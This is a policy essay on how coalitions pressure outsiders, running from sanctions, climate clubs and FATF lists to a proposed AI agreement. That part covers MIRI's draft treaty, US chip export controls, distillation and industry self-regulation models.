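Even when a large coalition imposes sanctions, the target can still trade with countries outside it. In 2021 China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports. By early 2023, a year after Western countries imposed sweeping sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, China and India were buying nearly 75%. Russia also made trade with some of its remaining partners easier. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues estimate in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that the cost of trading with India, China and Turkey fell, and that this may have offset the effect of the Western sanctions or even left Russia better off.

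That last possibility depends on a model of trade that doesn't account for particular goods Russia can't easily replace. But it shows how much an outsider can gain from other outsiders. KSE (2025), a Ukrainian economics school, points out that a broad coalition helps mainly because it leaves fewer routes around the sanctions.

Governments that impose sanctions can also punish third parties that deal with the target, a practice known as *secondary sanctions*. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for handling payments for countries under American sanctions. Such pressure can be very effective. One estimate found that American pressure on third countries did significantly more damage to Cuba than the American embargo itself. But this pressure also gives banks and governments a reason to build payment systems that the United States can't reach, so the threat may weaken with use.

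Some trade often continues between the sender and the target as well. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues found in *From imposition to lifting* (2026) that complete trade sanctions remove about 58% of the trade between two countries, and that trade recovers surprisingly quickly once the sanctions end. This quick recovery helps a coalition because it makes lifting sanctions a valuable reward for a country that joins.

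### The tipping point

A penalty on outsiders can grow with each country that joins, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did. The earlier game of 20 countries shows how many members such a penalty needs before it works. In that game, a country that restrained itself lost 3.5 and gave every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, so its net loss was 2.5. Only four countries restrained themselves.

Now suppose each member imposes a loss of 0.25 on every outsider, for example through a tariff. An outsider that faces 10 members loses 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, which equals the net cost of joining. A member that leaves saves 2.5 but loses 0.25 for each member that remains.

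| Members | Penalty on each outsider | What an outsider gains by joining | What a member gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.50 | −1.00 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 19 | 4.75 | 2.25 | −2.00 |

With nine members, no outsider wants to join and every member wants to leave. Each departure makes the penalty smaller and the next departure more attractive, so the coalition shrinks until it is back to four. With 11 members, an outsider does better by joining. Each new member raises the penalty on the rest, so they join one after another until all 20 are in. The full coalition holds because a country that left would get 19 − 4.75 = 14.25 instead of 16.5.

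With exactly 10 members, an outsider is indifferent between joining and staying out, and a member still gains a little by leaving, so the organisers would want one or two members to spare. They could have the treaty and its penalties take effect only once 12 countries have ratified it. A country could then sign without the risk of being stuck in a collapsing coalition.

Evasion can eliminate the tipping point. If outsiders can escape half of each penalty by trading with one another, each member inflicts a loss of 0.125. Even 19 members would impose a loss of only 2.375, which is less than the cost of joining.

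Penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. A tariff raises prices at home, and an export ban loses customers. Suppose each member loses 0.05 for every outsider it punishes. A country that joins must then help punish outsiders, so the tipping point rises from 10 members to 12. If punishing an outsider hurts a member as much as it hurts the outsider, the tipping point rises to 15. The burden is heaviest at the start, when a few members have to punish many outsiders, and disappears once everyone has joined.

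Each member would also rather leave the punishing to the others, unless it gains from the punishment, as members did from the ban on foreign CFCs.

In most past cases, sanctions have cost the countries imposing them little, largely because those countries were much bigger than their targets and could choose which goods to restrict. Oil is an exception. Peez recounts that in May 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz closed by the war with Iran, the Trump administration temporarily let buyers purchase Russian and even Iranian oil to contain the costs. A target watching this would have learned that the United States may not keep its sanctions in place when fuel prices rise.

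### A climate club

The economist William Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods. A tariff on the carbon in traded goods would put too little pressure on non-members, because most emissions come from things that countries don't trade, such as electricity for their own homes.

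Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived at any price. With carbon at $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, that took a tariff of about 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not achieve full participation. So the penalty has to be larger when members must do more, much as Downs and colleagues found that deeper cuts in trade barriers need longer retaliation.

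In the model, members may also gain slightly from imposing small tariffs on outsiders, because a large importer that taxes foreign goods can push down the price foreigners charge. This makes the threat of tariffs easier to believe.

The simulation's weakest point is its assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. China or the United States could respond with tariffs of its own, and club members would then lose by carrying out their threat. The club would also break the rules of the World Trade Organization, which generally forbid its members to discriminate among one another. Nordhaus recognised this and wanted the rules changed, but that would need the consent of countries that expect to be punished. Poorer countries could also object that the tariff penalises them for a problem that richer countries mostly caused. The simulation shows that a large club would hold together, but it doesn't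 explain how the first few members get past the tipping point.

No government has built such a club, so these results come only from simulations. But Farrokhi and Lashkaripour used a more detailed model of world trade in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025) and also found that penalties for staying outside could cut emissions a great deal. In their model, border taxes based on the carbon in each product reduced emissions very little.

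### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU has chosen a border tax of that second kind. It charges its own heavy industry for emissions, and its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism extends the charge to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers began reporting emissions in October 2023, and the charge applies to goods that enter from January 2026. The main aim is to stop factories from moving to countries with laxer rules.

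The EU's carbon border charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon, because importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne, the importer owes €160 once the charge is fully in force. If the exporting country charges €30 a tonne itself, the total is still €160, but €60 goes to that country's treasury and only €100 to the EU.

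Several countries have moved toward carbon markets since the EU announced its carbon border charge. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel, aluminium and cement to Europe, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and Turkish officials openly linked it to the European charge. Brazil passed a carbon market law in December 2024. China extended its own market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and India has been preparing one.

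Turkey is the clearest case of European influence. China had been running regional carbon markets since 2013, and Brazil had debated its law for years, so Europe may have only sped up decisions they would have made anyway. China's carbon price was still a small fraction of Europe's in 2025. A country can satisfy the EU without changing much by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Russia has challenged the EU's carbon border charge at the World Trade Organization, and India and China have called it protectionist.

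Governments passed these laws before anyone had paid the charge. Importers can't buy the certificates for 2026 until February 2027. The charge starts at a small fraction of its full level, because European producers still get most of their permits free, and reaches the full level only in 2034. Any influence the charge has had so far has therefore come from the expectation of paying it, which fits Drezner's evidence on threats. It is too early to tell whether governments will keep raising their carbon prices as the charge grows.

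### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

Laggards have faced a different kind of pressure in banking. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Almost every country has promised to follow them, but many do so late or only in part.

Assessors from other countries first examine a country's laws and how well they work. If they find serious gaps, the country usually has about a year to make progress. If it doesn't, the Task Force places it on what is known as the grey list, and the government agrees to a plan with deadlines. The country comes off the list after it has completed the plan and inspectors have visited to check. The Task Force puts the worst cases on a separate black list and asks all countries to take special precautions with them. In 2025 the countries on the black list were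 North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. The pressure comes mostly from banks and investors, who see more risk in the country and ask more questions or take their business elsewhere. Each bank acts to protect itself, which avoids the usual difficulty of getting members to punish a country at their own expense.

The damage can be large. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. This figure measures capital inflows rather than income, so it isn't comparable with the 3.3% loss from successful sanctions. Countries on the list also tend to have other problems that put investors off, and statistical methods can only partly separate the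 effects of those problems from the effect of listing. Some studies of earlier blacklists found little or no effect.

The Task Force reported in February 2025 that it had publicly listed 114 countries and territories, and that 86 of them had made the required reforms and been removed from its list. Some would have reformed anyway, but Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries were more likely than others to criminalize terrorist financing.

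Practice has changed less. In a 2022 review, the Task Force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36% in 2012. But nearly all the countries it had assessed still got low or moderate marks for how well their banks and other businesses prevented these crimes. A parliament can pass a law in a few months, but training investigators and winning cases takes years and may upset powerful people.

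Pakistan's case shows both the strength and the limits of the lists. Pakistan came off the grey list in 2015 but was back on it in 2018, and this time the Task Force wanted prosecutions as well as laws. Governments had pressed Pakistan for more than a decade to act against Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States accuse of planning the 2008 attacks on Mumbai. In 2020 a Pakistani court jailed him for financing terrorism, and Pakistan left the list again in 2022.

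An AI agreement could use lists in the same way if insurers, lenders and customers cared about them. The lists would have to be based on tests of what developers do, because rewarding published safety plans would mostly produce more of the thin documents that followed the Seoul commitments.

### Which targets give way, and when?

Countries are most likely to give way when they rely for trade or finance on the countries threatening sanctions, expect to stay on good terms with them, and would lose less by meeting the demand than by bearing the penalty. Many such countries give way before the penalty begins. But a coalition shouldn't give up if its threat fails, because 55% of the successes that Morgan and colleagues recorded, counting settlements, came after sanctions began.

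Those successes can take a long time. About half of the cases with a known end were over within a year, and three-quarters within 2.7 years. That is quick enough for a slow danger such as climate change, but much too slow for a follower only three to seven months behind the leading AI developers, unless the penalty also slows the follower's work directly.

The nuclear cases suggested that threats would have less effect on China than on countries that depend on American chips. The wider sanctions record suggests the same, because China is a rival and an autocracy, and the demand would affect something it regards as vital. Few past targets were as large as China, either. Hufbauer and colleagues found that the typical sender's economy was about 105 times as large as the target's, whereas the American economy is less than twice as large as China's.

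## What could an AI coalition offer or deny to a state outside it?

Ordinary trade sanctions may do little to a country as large as China, but an AI coalition could also control access to chips, data centres and models. The most complete plan for this is the draft treaty mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published it in November 2025 because it thinks AI developers are not on course to keep superintelligence under control.

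Members would ban the largest training runs. They would also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites open to inspectors.

### The draft's terms for outsiders

| Article | What it means for a state outside |
|---|---|
| I | Only members may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them |
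| VI | Members normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and need permission to sell it other advanced chips |
| VII | Inspectors watch how members' chips are used, so it can rent them only for permitted work |
| VIII | Members may not fund, host, teach or otherwise help prohibited research anywhere |
| X | The coalition encourages members to gather intelligence on it, and members offer asylum to whistleblowers |
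| XII | Members may sabotage, seize or destroy its AI hardware if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence |
| XV | A member that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice, and must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

Article VI would affect much more than AI, because the draft's definition of an advanced chip is broad enough to include the processors in phones and many cars. A coalition that applied it strictly could do a lot of damage to an outsider's economy. Except in emergencies, members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force.

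The articles do not ban AI services from outside the coalition, but MIRI recommends such a ban in a follow-up post, because foreign companies could otherwise undercut members' companies by spending less on safety. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, it would benefit the members' own industries, which makes the threat easier to believe. But it would not hurt developers who give their models away, since it works only against companies that earn money abroad.

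The main reward for joining is that a country may keep its chips, buy more, and go on using existing AI. The follow-up post adds access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and technical help for poorer members. Membership would also be cheap, since only the states on the governing council, at first the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget.

Joining would mean a loss of control, because any medium-sized training run would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. France or India would have to ask two foreign governments for permission. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-seat council with ten elected members, and every member pays. Middle-sized powers would probably prefer that version, though a council of 15 may be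 slower to agree.

Barrett points out that states can escape a treaty's penalties by withdrawing. To address this, the draft's withdrawal terms are meant to leave a departing country with fewer chips than it had as a member, but a government that has decided to race may refuse to hand any over. MIRI's team concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. The team mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft.

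### Why partial membership might be enough

MIRI's team accepts that one careless outsider could undo everyone else's restraint. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt. If the United States and China halted together, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

Enforcement is supposed to make the halt last much longer. Outsiders could not make the most advanced chips themselves, and their existing chips would wear out. Few people know how to build frontier models. By one estimate, the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

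The weak point is research that lets developers do more with fewer chips. The team cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose an outsider has 1% of the chips it would need to build a dangerous model. The time until that 1% is enough depends on how quickly its methods improve and how long its chips last:

| Improvement in the outsider's methods | Its chips all keep working | Half of its chips fail every three years |
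|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 4.2 years | 5.3 years |
| One and a half times a year | 11.4 years | 26 years |

Denying chips would therefore delay an outside state by decades only if it also slowed research. It probably would somewhat, because researchers need chips for experiments. But a single invention can save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold. This is why the draft also bars members from publishing such research or helping with it abroad.

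The argument also depends on China being a member, since hardly anyone outside the coalition could then build a frontier model. If China stayed out, the coalition would face an opponent that has its own chip industry and could supply other outsiders.

### Who controls the chips

| Step | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia (United States); Google and Amazon also design their own | Huawei and others design usable chips |
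| Building the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | No equivalent |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of the market | Makes less advanced chips, in smaller numbers |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Cannot yet make it at scale |

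The United States can't deny anyone chips without help from its allies. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how allies' laws limit that help. In early 2025, most allies could restrict particular goods but had nothing like the American blacklist of foreign companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for coordinating such controls, requires unanimity, includes Russia and can take three years to add an item. Washington gets around part of the problem by claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology. An AI treaty could give allies a clearer legal basis for their own controls.

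Taiwan makes most AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party to the agreement. MIRI's team suggests that Taiwan could instead declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The supply chain also gives other countries some leverage over the United States, and this leverage had no equivalent in the nuclear cases. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea stopped supplying American companies, frontier development in the United States would slow badly. They are very unlikely to try, since all three rely on American protection and the machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts.

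### Four years of American chip controls

The United States has been trying to deny chips to China since 2022. It has done so to keep its lead rather than to enforce an agreement, but the results show what denial can do to a large outsider.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales to China of the best AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had been selling to China instead |
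| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, a still weaker chip made for China |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the much stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts data centres in other countries that rent chips to Chinese companies |

The United States reversed its ban on selling H20 chips to China (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The sales allowed in January came with a 25% tariff, a limit on volume and testing by an outside laboratory (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*).

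The controls have left China far behind in hardware. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis of company plans projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese AI executives also name the shortage of chips as their main constraint, and one called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge".

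But many restricted chips have got through. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that would be about a million chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips involved may also have gone to China.

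Chinese companies could also rent the chips legally, because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in South-East Asian data centres. BIS (2026), the agency that runs American export controls, announced in November that it would close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence if they use restricted chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think buyers are too likely to pass chips on.

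It took four years to close that gap, and enforcement has been lenient. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they operate. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that data centres that had received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice. A coalition that allowed this would deny outsiders future chips but leave them the ones they already had.

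### Copying a model by asking it questions

China lags much further behind in its supply of chips than in its AI models. One reason may be *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. A developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model, records the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can do this without the rival's files, as long as it has enough accounts, and it can open more under false names if the rival bans it. Distillation also saves computation, because the rival has already done the trial and error needed to produce good answers.

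Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July 2026 that the American lead averaged six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If so, distillation has halved the lead. Chhabra works for a company that loses business to distilled models, so the estimate may be high. But Chhabra also said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week over distillation, which at least suggests that many people think it is worth the effort.

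Export controls are poorly suited to stopping this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that controls on software and technical data generally exempt anything already public, and that officials can't see a transfer over the internet the way they can a crate at a port. Most models also have so many civilian uses that it is hard to define which ones to restrict.

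A coalition could stop selling outside countries access to its best models, which MIRI's team lists as a possible extra step. This would make the models harder to copy, but it would also cut off hospitals and businesses in those countries and push them towards models from other outsiders.

Distillation is less dangerous during a pause than during a race, because followers soon run out of better models to copy. But if the pause began too late, followers could still copy models that were already dangerous.

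### Keep the lead or share the benefits?

Anthropic wants the United States to close the loopholes, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. It also fears that the Chinese government would use the best AI for repression, and notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

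A longer lead would also leave more room for the slowdown that Amodei proposed, which he limited to the size of the American lead.

Anthropic adds that China is most likely to cooperate on safety when the United States is well ahead. But in 2026, Trump cited the American lead when he rejected joint safety work. In Gan's model, a bigger lead also makes the follower more tempted to cheat.

Denial can also reduce the value of what the coalition could later offer. Suppose a follower values access to foreign chips at 10 and the harm from an agreement's limits at 6. It would accept the limits in return for chips. But if years of denial lead it to build factories that meet half its needs, access is worth only 5 to it, and it would refuse.

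Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls and has little to show for it. The Huawei figures support this. Huawei covers more than 4% of China's needs, since China needs far fewer chips than Nvidia sells worldwide, but the offer of foreign chips has probably kept most of its value to Chinese companies. The Chinese government may value it less. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale again. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China. The American conditions may explain some of that, but the Chinese government has seen its supply cut off twice and has good reason not to rely on it again.

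The January decision also offered the chips on the wrong terms, since Washington asked for a tariff and checks on the buyers but not for any limit on Chinese AI development. The November rule wasn't tied to an agreement either. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the rule came out in the week Trump was due to visit China, and that his administration was divided over chip sales. China could not have secured the January decision or avoided the November rule by being more careful with AI.

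In June 2026, Amodei proposed that democracies share chips among themselves and restrict adversaries. Jordan Ryan objects to any closed coalition in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), arguing that inspectors are needed where the risks are, including in countries the members don't trust, and that states are unlikely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan seems right about inspections, since a coalition without China would have no inspectors in the country most likely to overtake it.

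Renting out chips could ease the conflict between denying access and sharing it. Once China buys a chip, the United States can't take it back. If a Chinese company instead rents the chip in a monitored data centre abroad, the coalition can see roughly what the chip is doing, and can renew the lease every month as a reward or end it if China breaks its promises. The November rule makes this possible because BIS can grant licences as well as refuse them. Chinese companies evidently value the access. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. But renting is less attractive to China than buying, because the supplier could cut it off at any time.

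### Threatening to sabotage an outsider's project

If neither rewards nor denial works, a coalition could threaten to sabotage a dangerous project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the great powers already deter one another this way. They reasoned that no state could safely let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, so each would sabotage a rival that came close, by hacking its data centres or, if that failed, by bombing them. Because each state expects this, none should try to gain sole control. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

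The comparison is weak on detection, because a missile launch is unmistakable but a model can become much more capable without any change visible to a satellite. Developers can also spread training over several sites or keep copies of a model elsewhere, so an attack may only delay them.

The risk of escalation makes the threat hard to carry out. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival succeeded and 1,000 in a war. An attack with a 2% chance of starting a war then carries an expected loss of 20 from war. If the attack is sure to stop the project, it is worthwhile only if the state thinks the rival is at least 20% likely to succeed. If the attack has a 50% chance of working, the rival's chance of success must be at least 40%. A state would therefore tend to wait for strong evidence, and by the time it had any, the project might be nearly finished. A state that overestimates its rival's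 progress could also start an unnecessary war.

The MIRI draft includes rules meant to make force more predictable. An attacker has to explain its purpose publicly, name its targets and state what would end the attack. Other members promise not to retaliate, but the target is often an outsider that has made no such promise. The American and Chinese governments also sit on the council that reviews each attack. Its decisions need consensus, so either could block a finding against itself.

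The threat of sabotage is most credible against a small state with one known data centre. Against a nuclear power, it is probably useful mainly as a lingering risk that makes an agreement look safer than a race. Carrying out the threat could also leave the coalition unable to monitor the programme, as happened when the bombing of Iran ended inspections at the damaged sites.

### A great power with its own chips

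China is the obvious example. Denying it chips slows it down, but it has stayed within months of the frontier despite four years of controls. It can also retaliate. According to CSIS, China has passed at least five laws since 2020 that expanded its tools for economic pressure, and it refines most of the world's rare earths, which electronics makers everywhere need.

The MIRI draft offers China equal control over the rules, a veto, and inspectors inside American data centres. These probably matter more to China than chips, because its public complaint is about who governs AI and it has reason to fear that the United States would use a pause to advance in secret. Rented chips could be an additional reward, but none of these offers will persuade a government that thinks the danger is small.

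### A rich state that hosts imported chips

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and cheap energy, but they import their AI chips. A coalition has much more influence over such states because they need new chips every few years. Its influence depends on how far ahead these states plan and on whether anyone else will supply the chips.

Suppose a state earns $10 billion a year from hosting data centres, $3 billion of it from Chinese customers. If it joined a coalition without China, it would have to turn those customers away. A fifth of its original chips wear out each year, and it could replace them if it joined, but outside the coalition it could get new ones only if China supplied them.

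| Income in billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |
| Stays out, no new chips | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Stays out, China replaces half | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 40 |

Without Chinese chips, the host does better over five years if it joins, but over the first three it does better outside. The coalition could remove that early advantage by compensating the host for the customers it loses in those years, or by guaranteeing it a place in the queue for new chips. If China replaces half of the host's worn-out chips, the host does better outside over the full five years. Huawei can barely supply China at present, so Chinese replacements are a later risk. Anthropic warns that they would come sooner if American chips met demand inside China and left Huawei's free for export. If China belonged to the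 coalition, the host would have no Chinese customers to turn away and no rival source of chips.

The November rule already exempts many shipments to American-owned data centres in the five named countries. A coalition could use the same approach elsewhere and let a host keep its chips if a company from a member state ran them. The host would keep the income but lose some control, which may be hard to accept for a government that built the data centres to become an AI power in its own right.

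### A poor state with few chips

A country with almost no AI chips can't build a frontier model, and it has nothing for the coalition to cut off. Such a country still matters a little, because a developer escaping the rules could move researchers or a hidden cluster there, and because each outsider is one more place to watch. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate to join mainly because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies.

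The coalition should therefore pay for the inspections, which would cost little where there is little to inspect. It could also offer computing time for local universities and health services, and help defending hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks. Ryan points out that poor countries are among the most exposed to such attacks and to engineered diseases, and wants them to help set the testing standards instead of just receiving benefits that richer countries choose to distribute. The coalition would give up little by granting them a few seats, though it would need a way to keep urgent technical decisions fast.

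Any such package should go to every poor country that joins. If the coalition paid only those that had begun trying to attract a renegade laboratory, other poor countries would have a reason to do the same.

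## What can bring in a company that will not join?

A government can order a company to obey a rule, which no coalition can do to a great power. But governments have been slow to do this with AI developers, and the developers have offered to regulate themselves. Other dangerous industries have made the same offer, and the results have varied widely.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The disaster damaged the chemical industry's reputation, and by 1990 14% of Americans thought well of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members, about 180 companies, had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The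 programme did not require outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether this worked. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Lenox says in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that they sampled 1,500 companies and allowed for each plant's size and products. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had also attracted companies that were dirtier than others in the same line of business.

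King and Lenox suggest that membership can hide careless companies. If every member displays the same badge, outsiders can't tell which members are careful, and the careless ones get a better reputation than they have earned.

Later evidence is more mixed. Between 1988 and 2001, plants whose owners belonged to the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. But membership seems to have cut accidents by more than half. The likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary club can teach companies to do what is already in their interest. In AI that might include protecting model weights from thieves, but probably not slowing down.

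### Nuclear operators that pay for each other's accidents

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and relied on peer pressure.

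INPO had much stronger backing than Responsible Care, including from a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a utility or close its plant. Its inspectors had to read INPO's confidential reports and check that the utility had disclosed every significant safety problem. INPO could also take problems to the superiors of a plant's managers. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO told the owner's board that its management was failing, and the top executives left.

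Companies also faced financial pressure. According to a presentation published by CSIS, INPO's ratings affect insurance premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than that reactor's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that refused INPO's inspections.

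INPO's effect is harder to measure, because no utility stayed outside for comparison and the regulator tightened its own rules after the accident. Unlike AI developers, most of the utilities had a regional monopoly, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another.

INPO now has holdouts. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Insurers may persuade these companies to join, but only once the companies have a reactor to insure. An AI developer could be dangerous before it has a product to insure or sell.

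A law could give AI developers a similar interest in each other's safety by making them share the cost of accidents. Suppose five developers had to split the bill equally for a $50 billion accident at any of them. A careless rival with a 2% chance of such an accident each year would cost each of the others $200 million a year on average, so they would have good reason to demand inspections. This would not work for a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay.

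### Would the White House Accord slow anyone down?

Unlike the original Responsible Care, the White House Accord requires an outside auditor, but no regulator or insurer backs it. Even good audits might do little about the race between companies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that the Accord will not slow development because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

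Gan's model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three equal companies each decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
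|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| All three race, with five times the safety effort | 75% | 54% |
| One nearly stops and the other two race | 35% at each of the two | 57% |
| A common rule that delays the finish by a year at most | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

A month's delay lowers a company's expected payoff by 0.25% because it earns its money later, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win, for a total of 2.75%. If one of three companies slows down alone, it removes only a third of the danger that a joint slowdown would. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%, for example from 50% to 54%. Under a common rule, an improvement of 0.25% is enough, because all three slow down together, which leaves their odds of winning unchanged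 and achieves the whole reduction in danger.

The second row of the table shows the most that audits might achieve if they made every company raise its safety spending from 5% of compute to 25%. Development becomes less dangerous, so the companies race harder and lose part of the benefit. Gan's model probably exaggerates this effect. The companies in it spend 75% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety, which leaves none for customers, but the model omits the income they would lose.

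The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25%, and the common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. Writing the Accord's four layers into law would make them compulsory but still leave every company free to race. The model's only alternative to a common rule is for all the companies to publish their capability findings immediately so that nobody can get ahead, but foreign rivals would read them too.

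### Laws that don't need a signature

The EU's AI Act binds Meta, although Meta refused to sign the code of practice. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could be fined up to €6 billion. A company can still avoid the Act by keeping a model out of the EU, and the Act does little about a model that its developer uses only internally outside the EU.

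Three American states have passed narrower laws, which require large developers to be open about their safety work.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
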